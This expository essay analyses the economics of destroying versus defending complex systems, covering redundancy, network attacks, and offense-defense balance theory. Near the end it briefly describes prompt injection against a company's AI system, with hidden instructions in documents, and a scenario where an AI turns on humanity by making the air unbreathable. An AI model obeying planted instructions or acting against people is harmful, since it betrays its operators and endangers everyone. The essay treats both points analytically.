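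The gap closes if a repair crew can fit a new part for $1,000, because each attack then costs the attacker as much as the repair costs the owner. Breaking one part also stops the machine without destroying most of its value, since the other 99 parts are still worth $99,000 to anyone who can replace the broken one. But nobody can restart a dead body by fixing whatever failed first.

### Choosing the weakest part

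Real parts aren't equally strong. Suppose the cost of breaking a part could be anything from zero to $1,000, with every amount equally likely. An attacker who picks a part at random will pay $500 on average. An attacker who knows the machine will pick the cheapest part to break, and the expected cost of breaking the weakest of n parts is

$1,000 / (n + 1)

This comes to about $10 for 100 parts and about $1 for 1,000, so adding parts makes the machine easier to break, even if the new parts are as strong as the old ones.

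If a machine has 100 parts, knowing which one is weakest makes attacking it about fifty times cheaper. An arsonist has the same kind of advantage over a random spark. Sometimes the attacker has to spend money to learn this, by studying the machine or bribing someone who built it. If that costs more than $490, a blind attack is cheaper.

The owner can respond by strengthening the weakest parts. Suppose each dollar spent on a part adds a dollar to the cost of breaking it. To make every part cost at least D dollars to break, the owner has to improve about D/10 of the 100 parts by an average of D/2 dollars each, which costs about D²/20 dollars in total. Raising the minimum to $100 costs about $500 and makes the cheapest attack ten times as expensive. Raising it to $500 costs about $12,500. About fifty parts are then at the minimum, so each further dollar added to the cheapest attack costs the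 owner about $50.

A shared defense avoids much of this expense. If the owner puts the machine behind a fence that costs $500 to get through, an attacker has to spend $500 to reach any part, so the owner doesn't need a separate fence for each one.

Few valuable things need every part. Even a house of cards usually stays up if someone takes a card off the top, and people can live without a spleen or with only one kidney. Suppose an airliner with six million parts, about as many as a Boeing 747, crashes once in five million flights. If the failure of any part caused a crash, each part could fail only about once in 30 trillion flights. Even rivets are not that reliable. The airliner flies safely because many of its parts can fail without causing a crash, and because its designers added backups for the important ones.

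The arithmetic therefore applies in full only to parts that nothing else can replace. A complicated thing may have very few of these, which can make it much tougher than its total number of parts suggests. But an attacker who finds one still gets the full advantage, and until the part fails, the owner may not know that nothing else can replace it.

### Motives

Even when destruction is easy, it does less harm if hardly anybody wants it. William MacAskill sees this as a reason for optimism in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), because people sometimes produce good things for their own sake but rarely produce bad things that way. He thinks most atrocities are means to some other end or side effects of pursuing one, and that even sadists may partly want power and status. He told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, that he finds this argument "very powerful", though the evidence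 on whether the future will be good is weak overall. He can imagine a society that thinks carefully and then tries to build the best world it can, but finds it very hard to imagine one where everybody gets together to build the worst.

Small-scale experiments suggest that spite is more common than we might expect from this. *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* combines results from many games in which players can destroy other people's payoffs. Players did so in about 30 percent of cases, and destroyed 20 percent of the maximum on average. They destroyed less often when other people were watching or when the procedure was fair. These results don't refute MacAskill, because some players may have wanted to even out unequal payments or punish unfairness. Destroying a few dollars of a stranger's payoff is also very different from wanting the worst possible world.

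Rare motives can matter a lot when one person is enough to break something. If one person in ten million wanted a catastrophe, that would be about 800 people worldwide. They would have little influence over what a whole civilization tries to build, which is mainly what MacAskill considers, but they matter much more if some of them can reach a part that everyone depends on. This was Persson and Savulescu's original worry about wicked minorities, and it is compatible with MacAskill's view of what most people want.

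In their 2024 paper, Persson and Savulescu give a different reply, which doesn't depend on anyone being wicked. They grant that people may never do harm for its own sake, but argue that ordinary selfishness is dangerous enough when harm is easy to do. People favor themselves and those close to them, so they will sometimes wreck other people's lives for much smaller benefits to themselves. For example, a government might use nuclear weapons to gain power without valuing the deaths. People also make mistakes, and Persson and Savulescu expect most mistakes to do harm, for the same reason that a random disturbance usually spoils a sand castle.

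The damage may also last longer than the benefits, because a good life needs constant upkeep while its absence needs none. Persson and Savulescu add that the worst pains are more intense than the greatest pleasures, and MacAskill accepts this as a reason for pessimism.

They also claim that the ease of causing harm explains why technology has produced weapons of mass destruction but nothing that could do comparable good. This is doubtful, because synthetic fertilizer helps feed roughly half the people alive, and the smallpox vaccine has prevented more deaths than most wars have caused.

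The reply does show that good motives can't guarantee a good future. MacAskill has since become more cautious about this. His 2025 Forethought essay with Fin Moorhouse argues that if nobody aimed for a nearly ideal future, reaching one would be an extraordinary coincidence unless some other incentive steered society there. They compare this to a ship whose crew don't care which island they reach but are paid only if they do their jobs. So good motives may be necessary for the best futures, but Persson and Savulescu's argument explains why they may not be enough.

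This argument is much less convincing as an account of how the worst futures would come about. MacAskill finds it hard to see how a civilization of enormous numbers of miserable people across the cosmos could ever exist, and Persson and Savulescu answer that mistakes and side effects could produce one. But that civilization would need food and repairs, as a torturer's prison does, so a mistake that broke something essential would probably end it. If complex things are easy to break, extinction and collapse become more likely, but vast and lasting hells become less likely.

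Something bad can more plausibly last when somebody gains from keeping it going. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that factory farms have caused an enormous amount of suffering, and they don't depend on anyone breaking anything. Farmers build the sheds, feed the animals and replace the ones that die because people will pay for cheap meat.

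## Copies, spare parts and repair

A machine with 100 essential parts is easy to stop because every part has to work. A text with 100 copies is hard to destroy because only one copy has to survive. Redundancy means having more copies or parts than necessary, so that some can fail without anyone losing the function. If each of k copies has a chance q of disappearing, independently of the others, the chance that all of them disappear is

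qᵏ

If twenty copies each face an independent 50 percent risk of disappearing, the chance of losing all of them is about one in a million.

Those odds apply to accidents, or to an attacker who gets one try at each copy, but an attacker who can keep trying does better. Suppose each try costs $1,000 and works half the time. An attacker who can see which copies are left will need 40 tries on average to destroy all 20, at a cost of $40,000. One who can't see the results has to make about five tries at every copy, or 100 in all, for an even chance of destroying them all. So each extra copy halves the risk from accidents but adds only $2,000 to the average cost for an attacker who can see which copies are left.

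That is still worthwhile for the owner if a copy costs less than $2,000, and another copy of a text costs almost nothing. Even large archives are cheap to copy. At $50 a terabyte, disks for a second copy of the 858 terabytes that burned in Daejeon would have cost about $43,000, plus wages for running the backups.

### Spare parts

Physical spares cost more. The machine in the last section had 100 parts that cost $1,000 each and worked 99 percent of the time, so the whole machine worked only 37 percent of the time. If the owner spent another $100,000 on a second machine, at least one of the two would work 60 percent of the time. If the owner instead spent that money on a spare for every part, ready to take over when the original fails, the machine would work 99 percent of the time, because both parts of a pair fail together only once in 10,000 times.

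The spares help much less against sabotage. The attacker now has to break both a part and its spare, which costs $2,000 instead of $1,000. But the owner has also spent twice as much, so the machine still costs a hundred times as much to build as to stop. Spares work better against attackers when only a few parts are essential. If the machine could run without 95 of its parts, nine spares for each of the other five would cost $45,000 and make the cheapest attack ten times as expensive.

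Copies also need replacing. Suppose a library has three copies of a book, and each has a 10 percent chance of being lost in any year. If nobody replaces lost copies, the chance that all three are gone after fifty years is about 98 percent. If a librarian replaces them at the end of every year, the book disappears only if all three are lost in the same year, which has about a 5 percent chance of happening within fifty years. Gács (1986) makes the same point about computers, where information decays wherever it is stored, so something has to actively maintain it.

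### Correcting errors

A copy can also survive but contain errors. When two copies disagree, you can't tell from them alone which is right, but if a third matches one of them, the version those two share is probably correct. If each copy has an independent 1 percent chance of an error in a given place, at least two of the three will be wrong there only about three times in 10,000.

Full copies are often unnecessary. If two disks hold the numbers 4 and 7, a third can store their sum, 11. If any one disk breaks, its number can be recovered from the other two. This takes half the extra storage of copying both numbers. If a disk silently changes a number instead, the sum no longer matches, but that doesn't show which of the three disks is wrong. Locating the error takes more check numbers like the sum.

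Both methods assume that whatever compares the copies works perfectly. The mathematician John von Neumann dropped that assumption in *Probabilistic Logics* (1956), where he asked how to build a reliable computer when every component sometimes misfires. His basic component takes three inputs and outputs whatever most of them carry. If each input is wrong with probability η and the component itself misfires with probability ε, all independently, its output is wrong with probability

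η* = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

If a component takes a majority vote of three inputs that are each wrong 5 percent of the time, and the component itself misfires 0.5 percent of the time, its output is wrong about 1.2 percent of the time. Voting again on three such outputs lowers the error to about 0.54 percent. More rounds can't lower it much further, because the last component still misfires 0.5 percent of the time. If components misfire more than one time in six, repeated voting raises the error until the output is wrong about half the time.

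Von Neumann avoided relying on a single last component by replacing each wire with a bundle of wires. He counted a bundle as "yes" if at least 93 percent of its wires were on and as "no" if at most 7 percent were. Between steps, extra components pull each bundle back toward all on or all off. This works only if components misfire less than about 1.07 percent of the time. If they misfire 0.5 percent of the time, the chance that a step fails falls from about 3 percent with 1,000 wires in each bundle to less than one in a billion with 10,000.

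So people can build a machine as reliable as they like from unreliable parts, but it can take a very large number of them. Von Neumann calculated that for a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes to make one error every eight hours, each wire would have to be replaced by a bundle of 14,000, which he considered impractical with the technology of the time. With bundles that large, though, adding only 25 percent more wires would make the machine about 1,600 times more reliable.

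### Vandals on Wikipedia

Wikipedia is a good test of easy repair, because almost anyone can ruin an article in seconds and the site stores every earlier version. In *Creating, Destroying, and Restoring Value in Wikipedia*, Priedhorsky, Chen and colleagues (2007) measured how often readers saw the damage. They examined 58 million edits dating up to October 2006. They counted a version as damaged if someone later restored an earlier version and either left a comment about repairing vandalism or used a tool made for it. They estimated how many people had viewed each damaged version by extrapolating backwards from a sample of 2007 server logs.

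The study found 2.1 million incidents of damage, but only 0.37 percent of page views showed a damaged article. Editors repaired 42 percent of the incidents within about one view, but 11 percent lasted more than 100 views and 0.06 percent lasted more than 10,000. Somebody blanked the article "Message" in early 2006, and people opened it about 120,000 times in the 35 hours before anyone restored it.

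Restoring an article takes a click, so defenders spend most of their effort finding the damage. Priedhorsky and colleagues suggested having someone look at every edit, which they assumed would take 30 seconds each. With one incident for every 27 edits, that comes to nearly 14 minutes of checking per incident, probably far longer than the vandal spent. Wikipedia could do this much checking because it had many volunteers and relatively few vandals. By October 2006, the share of article views that showed damage had risen to 0.67 percent, mostly because damage had become more common. Automatic repair programs seemed to have stopped the rise that year. By 2010, editors were undoing about one edit in ten, though many of those edits were disagreements rather than damage.

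These figures leave out damage that nobody noticed. When three judges checked a sample, the rule for spotting damage caught only 62 percent of it, and even the judges could miss a plausible lie. Misinformation made up a fifth of the incidents in the sample, and the judges agreed about it far less often than about deleted text.

### Hubs

A network can have plenty of alternative routes and still depend on a few places. *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) compared two computer-generated networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one, every node had roughly the same number of links. The other was scale-free, meaning the share of nodes with k links falls as a power of k, so most nodes have very few links and a few hubs have a great many.

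They removed nodes from each network, either at random or starting with the best connected. Removing a random 5 percent from the scale-free network did not change the average number of steps between the remaining nodes, because nearly all the lost nodes had few connections. Removing the best-connected 5 percent doubled that average. The scale-free network broke into fragments once it had lost its best-connected 18 percent, while random losses only shrank it slowly. The even network broke up after losing about 28 percent of its nodes, whether they were removed at random or in order of connections. A mapped network of 6,209 Internet providers broke up after losing its best-connected 3 percent. *Statistical mechanics of complex networks* gives similar results for food webs, which hold together until about 95 percent of species disappear at random but break up after losing the 20 percent with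 the most connections.

Researchers have since questioned how common such networks are. Broido and Clauset (2018), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, tested 927 sets of network data and found the strongest evidence of a scale-free pattern in only 4 percent and the weakest in 52 percent. *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) defends the older view, arguing that many networks fit the pattern once the analysis allows for their limited size. The dispute matters less for attackers than it might seem, because Broido and Clauset's networks generally had a few nodes with far more links than the rest, even when the number of links per node didn't follow a power law.

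The cost of removing a hub matters more. Albert and colleagues measured an attack's cost by the number of nodes removed, so closing a huge exchange cost the same as closing a village one. In *Underestimated cost of targeted attacks on complex networks* (2017), Ren, Gleinig and colleagues instead assumed that removing a node costs as much as cutting all its links. Under that assumption, targeting hubs was no better than removing nodes at random on four of their eight networks, including a map of Internet providers. *Network resilience against intelligent attacks constrained by degree dependent node removal cost* (2010) concludes that if the cost rises fast enough with the number of links, networks with hubs resist attack better than random networks do.

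But an attacker who can choose individual links doesn't need to remove any hubs. Ren and colleagues used an algorithm that looks for the few links between large groups of nodes. On a power grid with 4,941 stations, cutting the right 10 percent of the lines left no connected piece larger than 54 stations. The attacker would need a good map of the grid and would have to cut about 660 lines before repair crews could reconnect them. The grid example shows that a set of targets can do nearly all the damage without being the best possible set. Finding the best set is extremely hard, since even 50 nodes allow about 10¹⁵ combinations, according to *Robustness and resilience of complex networks* (Artime, Grassia and colleagues, 2025).

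The Internet result has another weakness. Each node on that map was a whole provider, and *Towards a Theory of Scale-Free Graphs* questions what it could mean to attack and disable a company such as Sprintlink. The map also leaves out the software that redirects traffic when a connection fails. *Another view of the Internet's fragility* (2005) reports that John Doyle and colleagues found that the Internet, at the level of physical routers, lacks most of the features that scale-free models predict. The general finding still holds, and Artime and colleagues still describe networks with hubs as "robust-yet-fragile", but the claim that removing 3 percent of its nodes would break up the Internet is much weaker.

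### Bombed cities

American bombers attacked 66 Japanese cities in the Second World War, destroying almost half of their buildings and two-thirds of their productive capacity. About 300,000 people died. In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, Davis and Weinstein (2002) asked whether the cities returned to their earlier size relative to other cities. They compared population growth in 303 cities before, during and after the war, and used deaths and destroyed buildings per resident to isolate the effect of the bombing. About 80 percent of the 303 cities had escaped almost untouched and served as a comparison group.

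The typical bombed city had returned to its former share of Japan's population by 1960. After allowing for each city's prewar growth rate, Davis and Weinstein found that the recovery was about three-quarters complete by 1960 and complete by 1965. Hiroshima also returned to its old growth trend, though a little more slowly. Many of the bombed cities' missing residents were refugees who later went home, but that can't fully explain Hiroshima's recovery, because the bomb killed at least a fifth of its population.

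Population share is a narrow measure of recovery because it doesn't show what the rebuilding cost, or whether people were as well off as they would have been without the war. Government reconstruction money explains less than one percentage point of the growth of the worst-hit cities, so most of the cost must have fallen on residents and businesses, or on programs that weren't aimed at particular cities.

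Later work supports and extends the basic finding. In *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure* (2004), Davis and Weinstein studied eight manufacturing industries in 114 cities and found that a city typically recovered its share of manufacturing as well as its population. *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure* follows Hiroshima block by block and shows that the city's destroyed center was its main business hub again within five years.

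Davis and Weinstein attribute recovery mostly to geography, since bombs don't remove a harbor or a river plain. But the observed advantages of different locations don't explain why Hiroshima's center recovered. Perhaps people went back there because they expected everyone else to.

No copy of Hiroshima existed, but much of what people needed to rebuild it survived the bombing, including the land, people's skills and memories, and other Japanese cities that could send cement and workers. Rebuilding would have been far slower if every city in Japan had burned.

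### When one event reaches every copy

The formula qᵏ holds only if the copies fail independently. A common-cause failure is one event that disables many copies or defenses at once. If an event with probability c destroys every copy, the chance of losing them all becomes

c + (1 − c)qᵏ

With c at 1 percent and q at 50 percent, ten copies reduce the risk to about 1.1 percent, but a million copies would still leave it at 1 percent. The owner can reduce the risk further only by making the copies less alike, for example by keeping them in different countries, on different equipment and under different managers.

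Von Neumann also assumed that failures were independent, and admitted that it would be "a good deal more realistic" to let them depend on one another. In 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 burst in flight, and the damage drained all three of the hydraulic systems that moved the plane's control surfaces. The systems were backups for one another, but all three ran through the tail. Keeping copies far apart, as with satellites or space habitats, helps against this kind of event. Nothing would help against vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a more stable state.

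Attackers look for common causes of failure. In the earlier example, destroying 20 copies one by one cost $40,000. If an attacker can delete all of them with one administrator's password, destroying the whole archive costs only as much as stealing that password, say $5,000.

Unnoticed damage can reach every copy without an attacker doing anything more. If an office makes a backup every night and keeps the last thirty, an error that nobody spots for forty days will be in all of them. Keeping one old copy would help more than making thirty more new ones. In October 2005 a vandal replaced the introduction of the Wikipedia article on the actor Daniel Baldwin with false claims. Priedhorsky and colleagues report that someone deleted the false text the next day but forgot to restore the real introduction, which stayed missing through five more versions, until February 2006. It was still easy to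 restore because the site had kept the old version.

### Things with no adequate copy

Some things, such as an original Rembrandt, have no copy that would satisfy everyone who values them. Seed banks and zoos can preserve many of a forest's species, but not its soil or the way its species live together. If a forest of 400-year-old trees is replanted, people go without trees that old for 400 years, and money can't shorten the wait much. Fifteen or twenty years is a quick recovery for a city, but a Hiroshima resident who was 70 in 1945 probably didn't live to see the city recover.

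People are the clearest example of a loss that replacement doesn't undo. Hiroshima regained its population, but partly with different people. The formula for redundancy gives the chance of losing *every* copy, which is what matters for a text because the last copy is as good as the first, but each person's death is a loss even if others survive. If 20 people each face a 50 percent chance of being killed, somebody will almost certainly survive, but on average ten will die. With 40 people, the group is even more likely to survive, but on average 20 will die.

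## When the defender can spend too: theories of the offense-defense balance

Copies and repairs limit the damage from a successful attack, but they can't undo losses such as deaths. To prevent those, the defender has to keep attacks from succeeding. The cost of doing so depends on the attacker, who can respond to better defenses by spending more. Political scientists study how much an attacker must spend, relative to the defender, to succeed, and they call this the offense-defense balance.

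In 1998, Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann gave a widely used definition of the offense-defense balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If it takes $3 million of soldiers and tanks to beat $1 million of defenders, the balance is 3, and a higher number is better for the defender. The balance alone doesn't determine who will win, because a rich attacker may be able to afford three times what a poor defender spends.

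Theorists wanted this number mainly to explain wars. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that when attacking is easy, states feel more threatened by one another and have more reason to strike first. Historians often say that European governments misjudged the balance before the First World War. Machine guns and barbed wire had made conquest much harder, and governments didn't foresee the years of attrition that followed.

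### Taking a city and wrecking it

Schelling noted that a country can be much easier to wreck than to conquer. One reason is that the defender has some advantages only when the attacker wants to keep the place. A conqueror has to supply an army in enemy country and then garrison the towns, perhaps for decades. Someone who only wants to destroy a port can use weapons that a conqueror would avoid and leave right after the attack.

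Defenders also have fewer options when an attacker wants to burn down a town rather than capture it. They can't save the buildings by surrendering early, or recover them by retaking the town later.

Hiding places, bunkers and distance still help the defender, because the attacker has to find the target and reach it. Advancing soldiers are also easier to hit than soldiers behind cover, which is one reason for an old military rule that attackers need about three times as many troops as defenders at the point where they break through. Raiding parties face this problem on their way in, as invading armies do. Firing missiles from home avoids it, but the missiles still have to get past any defenses the defender has bought.

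The balance for destroying a city can therefore be much lower than the balance for capturing it, with the same armies and terrain. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, suggest speaking of "an" offense-defense balance for a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors.

### Ten mountain passes

Garfinkel and Dafoe also show that the balance can change when both sides spend more. Suppose a country can afford a wall along only half its border. Attackers will walk around it, so it does little good. Doubling the wall's length doubles its cost but makes it far more than twice as useful, because attackers can no longer walk around it. France's Maginot Line stopped short of the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap when it invaded in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have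 done better if both countries had spent twice as much.

They make this precise with a model of an invasion in which ten mountain passes cross a border. Each pass has room for at most 100 soldiers from each side, and attackers lose two soldiers for every defender they overcome. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so its best strategy is to post equal numbers in every pass. The attacker's best strategy is to fill as many passes as it can.

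In a simple example, a defender spreads its soldiers evenly across ten passes. Each pass has room for 100 attackers, and each defending soldier can stop two of them. If each side has 100 soldiers, all the attackers go through one pass, where 10 defenders stop 20 of them and 80 get through. If each side has 200, the attackers fill two passes with 20 defenders in each, so 80 are stopped and 120 get through. If each side has 500, every pass has 50 defenders, who can stop all 100 attackers that fit.

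| Defenders in total | Defenders in each pass | Attackers who get through if the sides are equal | Attackers needed to get 40 through | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 40 | 50 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 10 | 80 | 60 | 0.6 |
| 200 | 20 | 120 | 80 | 0.4 |
| 300 | 30 | 120 | 100 | 0.33 |
| 400 | 40 | 80 | 200 | 0.5 |
| 500 | 50 | 0 | impossible | none |

The last column gives Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio for an attacker who needs 40 soldiers on the far side, assuming soldiers cost both sides the same. The ratio falls to a third, then rises until no amount of spending by the attacker is enough. When the forces are small, the attacker can concentrate while the defender has to spread out. As they grow, the attacker runs out of room to concentrate, but the defender can still add soldiers to every pass.

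A saboteur may need to get only one person through the passes. Against 400 defenders, that takes 81 attackers, compared with 200 for an invasion. Sabotage still becomes impossible at 500 defenders if the passes are the only way in.

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together guarantee this pattern. A fully defended point must hold, the defender must be able to defend every point fully by spending enough, the attacker must find gaps when the defender spends less than that, and the attack's overall success must depend on breaking through somewhere. They don't claim that the pattern is universal.

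### Finding the flaws first

Their other main example is software. A zero day is a flaw that an attacker has found and the people responsible for the software have not. Suppose a program has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender independently finds and fixes D. The attacker can then expect to have

A × (N − D) / N

zero days. If the program has ten flaws and each side finds two, the attacker has 1.6 zero days on average. This rises to 2.5 if each side finds five, falls back to 1.6 if each finds eight, and reaches zero if each finds all ten.

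The formula also explains why some security researchers have doubted that looking for flaws does defenders much good. If a program has 1,000 flaws and each side finds ten, the defender's work leaves the attacker with an average of 9.9 zero days instead of ten. The attacker does worse if both sides tend to find the same flaws, as they might if they used the same automated tool. If both sides find exactly the same flaws, the attacker has no zero days.

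Programmers keep adding new flaws, so a defender has to find them faster than they appear. Many organizations fall far short of this. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) cite a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40 percent had adopted two-factor authentication. Such firms often escaped attack because there weren't enough skilled hackers to attack everyone. Murphy and Stone argue that AI removes this protection by making each attack cheaper. A large technology company may therefore spend enough to favor defense while most of its customers never do.

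More spending on defense can also help the attacker in relative terms. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models hacking with AI, where an attacker's AI works partly by eroding the defender's. The more AI the defender buys, the more there is to erode. The attacker's next dollar then becomes more effective relative to the defender's, so a defender who starts with the advantage can lose it.

### Missiles don't use passes

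Missile defense probably lacks one of the four conditions. Suppose a ship is under attack by A missiles and fires D interceptors, shared equally among them. Each interceptor has a chance P of destroying its missile, and every missile that survives hits the ship. The expected number of hits is

A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

If P is 80 percent, ten missiles against ten interceptors produce two hits on average, and 100 against 100 produce twenty. To keep the average at two, the ship needs about 263 interceptors against 100 missiles and about 3,940 against 1,000.

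Adding to an attack is cheaper than these totals suggest. When there are already 100 missiles, one more forces the defender to add about 3¼ interceptors. The cost-exchange ratio is the attacker's cost for one more unit of attack divided by the defender's cost of stopping it. If missiles and interceptors cost the same, the ratio here is about 0.3.

This arithmetic would not apply to a defender who could fill the sky with interceptors, but Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt this is possible, because the interceptors would get in each other's way. They find it more plausible with swarms of defensive drones, which can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn.

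If the ship has time to see which shots missed before firing again, it needs only about 123 interceptors against 100 missiles. But an average of two hits may still be far too many. A warship might survive that many small missiles, but two nuclear warheads would be a catastrophe for any city.

### When fighting damages the prize

Betto and Thomas (2023), in *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers*, treat war as an auction in which both sides pay what they bid, but only the higher bidder gets the prize. The prize is a piece of territory, and the attacker's bid damages it no matter who wins. If both sides pay the same price for each unit they bid, the attacker's chance of winning is

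(x − ln(1 + x)) / x²

where x is the damage done by each dollar the attacker spends. When x is close to zero, the two sides are about equally likely to win. When each dollar of attack does a dollar of damage, the attacker wins only 31 percent of the time, so the defender wins more than twice as often. At ten cents of damage per dollar, the attacker still wins 47 percent of the time.

The attacker does badly because a high bid costs money and also shrinks the prize it hopes to win, while the defender's bids don't shrink the prize. In the dollar-for-dollar case, the attacker wins about 44 percent of the time when it attacks, so much of the defender's advantage comes from the 31 percent of the time when the attacker doesn't attack at all.

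Even so, the fighting destroys an average of 19 percent of the territory's value. Subtracting that damage, the risk of losing the territory and the cost of defending it leaves the defender with only 31 percent of what the territory would have been worth in peace.

All this assumes that the attacker wants the territory in good condition, so the prospect of damage deters it. Suppose the attacker cares only about the damage, and would pay $1.50 to cause a dollar of it. Each dollar spent on the attack then brings a profit of 50 cents, win or lose, so the attacker will spend everything it has. The defender's bids can't help, because in this model they decide who owns the territory but don't protect it from damage.

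### Making an attack not worth the trouble

Real defenses can prevent damage or cut it short. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) studies both, using the example of a company that runs an AI system. Attackers look for inputs that make the system misbehave, such as instructions hidden in a document it reads. The company tries to find these inputs first.

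They prove that the company will eventually block every attack on a fixed, finite list if each unblocked attack always has at least some minimum chance of being found in each round of testing, repairs work, and later updates don't undo them. With 1,000 possible attacks and a 1 percent chance of finding each one per round, about 1,150 rounds are enough to be 99 percent sure of blocking them all.

The defender can block every attack much sooner if each repair blocks a whole family of them. Suppose each round tests one of the 1,000 attacks at random. Blocking all of them one at a time takes about 7,500 rounds on average. If the attacks fall into ten equal families and each repair blocks a whole family, it takes about 29 rounds.

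If the list of attacks keeps growing, however, the company may eventually block each one and still be vulnerable at every moment, because an attacker needs only one that is still open.

The company can also try to make searching for an attack unprofitable. In this part of the model, the company and the attacker race to find the same flaw. If the attacker wins, it profits for as long as the break-in lasts. The attacker gives up when

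m × μ ≥ v × r / c

where m is the rate at which the company finds flaws, μ is the rate at which it repairs break-ins, v is what the attacker earns per month of access, r is how fast a unit of effort finds flaws, and c is what that effort costs. The attacker sees the company's defenses before deciding how hard to search.

Suppose access is worth $4,000 a month to an attacker, and a unit of effort costs $1,000 and would find the flaw in a month on average. To deter the attacker, the company's monthly rates of finding flaws and repairing break-ins must have a product of at least 4. If the company takes a month to do each, the product is 1. It could reach 4 by doing both twice as fast or either one four times as fast.

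Deterrence may still cost more than it's worth. Suppose each month of access costs the company $8,000. With its original defenses, it can expect to lose $4,000. If raising the discovery rate by one per month costs $1,500, and raising the repair rate by one costs $2,000, deterring the attacker costs at least $3,430. The company does better with a smaller improvement, mostly in repair, which leaves a one in three chance of a break-in but ends it quickly. Its spending and expected losses then total about $3,030.

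Someone who wants to destroy data may gain everything as soon as the break-in succeeds. Faster repair then does nothing to deter the attack, so the company has to rely on finding the flaw first. If erasing the company's files is worth $4,000 to the attacker, the company has to find flaws four times a month. If the attacker values the damage enough, no company can afford the required rate. A backup might help more if the attacker wants the files to stay lost.

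Partial defenses can also provoke more effort from attackers. In *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, Ebel and Mitra (2022) found that as a defender spends more, the attacker at first spends more. Past a certain point the attacker cuts back, and at what they call the price of deterrence it stops altogether. A defender who runs out of money while the attacker is still increasing its spending will have paid for an arms race without ending the attacks.

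### Does the balance ever change much?

Maxwell Tabarrok argues that new technology rarely shifts the offense-defense balance by much. His main evidence is the share of the world's people killed in war each year from 1400 to 2013. It mostly varies between about 1 and 100 deaths per 100,000 people, but shows almost no long-run trend. The rate was about the same in 1640, when armies fought with swords and horses, as in 1940, when they had tanks and bombers. Computing power has become roughly ten million times cheaper since the 1970s without hackers taking over the internet, and reading a human genome has become about a million times cheaper without a noticeable rise in biological attacks.

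Tabarrok suggests this is because attackers also have to defend. An invader must hold what it conquers, and hackers need to protect their own computers. A technology that makes attacking easier therefore also makes defense harder for the people who use it. This explains wars between states better than it explains arson, since someone who burns down a library doesn't have a library of their own to protect.

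There is also an economic argument for stability. Suppose $10,000 of drones could sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier. The navy would still protect its carriers, because it can afford any defense that costs less than the losses it prevents. The more valuable the target, the more kinds of defense are worth buying. Long-range rifles made it much easier to shoot a president, and the Secret Service responded with armored cars and bulletproof glass.

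This argument sets an upper limit on the defender's losses, but the limit can be very high. A navy that has to spend $9 billion to save a $10 billion ship has lost most of the ship's value even if no one attacks. The argument also assumes that an adequate defense exists and that the defender has time to build it before the attack.

Cullen O'Keefe argues in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* (2024) that deaths are a poor measure of the offense-defense balance. The balance describes a pair of opponents, while the death rate covers the whole world. Strong defenses can also increase deaths by making wars last longer, as in the First World War. O'Keefe suggests looking at territory instead. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30 percent of the world's land, and he is nearly certain that the four most powerful groups 100,000 years ago controlled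 far less than 1 percent.

A stable death rate can also hide the harm done when insecurity keeps people from building things, which was Hobbes's point about farming and sailing. If online theft were much easier, people would keep less money online, and the share stolen might stay about the same. Encryption made online shopping practical, so this improvement in defense shows up mostly as a larger internet economy.

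O'Keefe's most important objection is that a temporary advantage can be enough. If one society uses it to exterminate another, a later return to the normal balance doesn't help the victims. He is mainly worried about a conflict between humans and AI, where he thinks Tabarrok's explanation might fail. For example, an AI that no longer needed people to maintain it could make the air unbreathable without much danger to itself.

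He also points out that the worst wars have become deadlier. The graph shows no conflict above 100 deaths per 100,000 people before 1600, but several since. A commenter replied that this may reflect the size of wars more than their intensity. The English Civil War killed perhaps 4.5 percent of the country's population but barely affected the world total, whereas the world wars involved much of the planet. That weakens the evidence about weapons, but a single war that involves much of the world is still more dangerous to humanity than many separate wars.

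Nuclear weapons are the clearest exception to the claim of stability. Another commenter on O'Keefe's essay noted that people already have the means to make the planet unfit for civilization, and that the defense so far has been to persuade them not to use it. The economic argument fails here even though the value at risk could hardly be greater. With four interceptors for every warhead, each 80 percent reliable, one or two out of 1,000 warheads would still get through on average, and real interceptors may all fail for the same reason. O'Keefe accepts much of this but thinks defense still matters, for example in preventing anyone who would use the weapons from gaining control of them.

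### More than one balance

Some people who work on AI and biological risks hope to speed up defensive technology until defense has the advantage. A critic objected in 2026 that every pair of rivals has two offense-defense balances, one for each direction of attack, rather than a single one, and that the two can shift in opposite directions.

Suppose country A needs $3 of attacking forces for every dollar that country B spends on defense, so B's defenders have a large advantage. But suppose B needs only 25 cents of attacking forces for every dollar of A's defenses, so A has to spend $4 on defense to match each dollar of B's attack. Defending is therefore even more expensive for A than attacking, and A may be tempted to strike first. Improving B's defenses a little wouldn't necessarily remove that temptation.

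A defense against one danger can also make another worse. A missile shield may frighten a rival, because its owner could attack with less fear of retaliation. Similarly, if a country sealed its borders so well that an epidemic inside could not get out, a neighbor that had held back from using biological weapons for fear of infecting its own people would have one less reason for restraint.

People also use "offense-defense balance" to mean different things. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several meanings, including how likely attacks are, how much damage they do, how difficult they are, and how much they help someone coerce others. These can move in opposite directions, since an aggressor may gain influence while the risk of an attack falls. The paper suggests that asking which side the balance favors is not very useful, and argues that the goal should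 be to push the balance toward defense either way.

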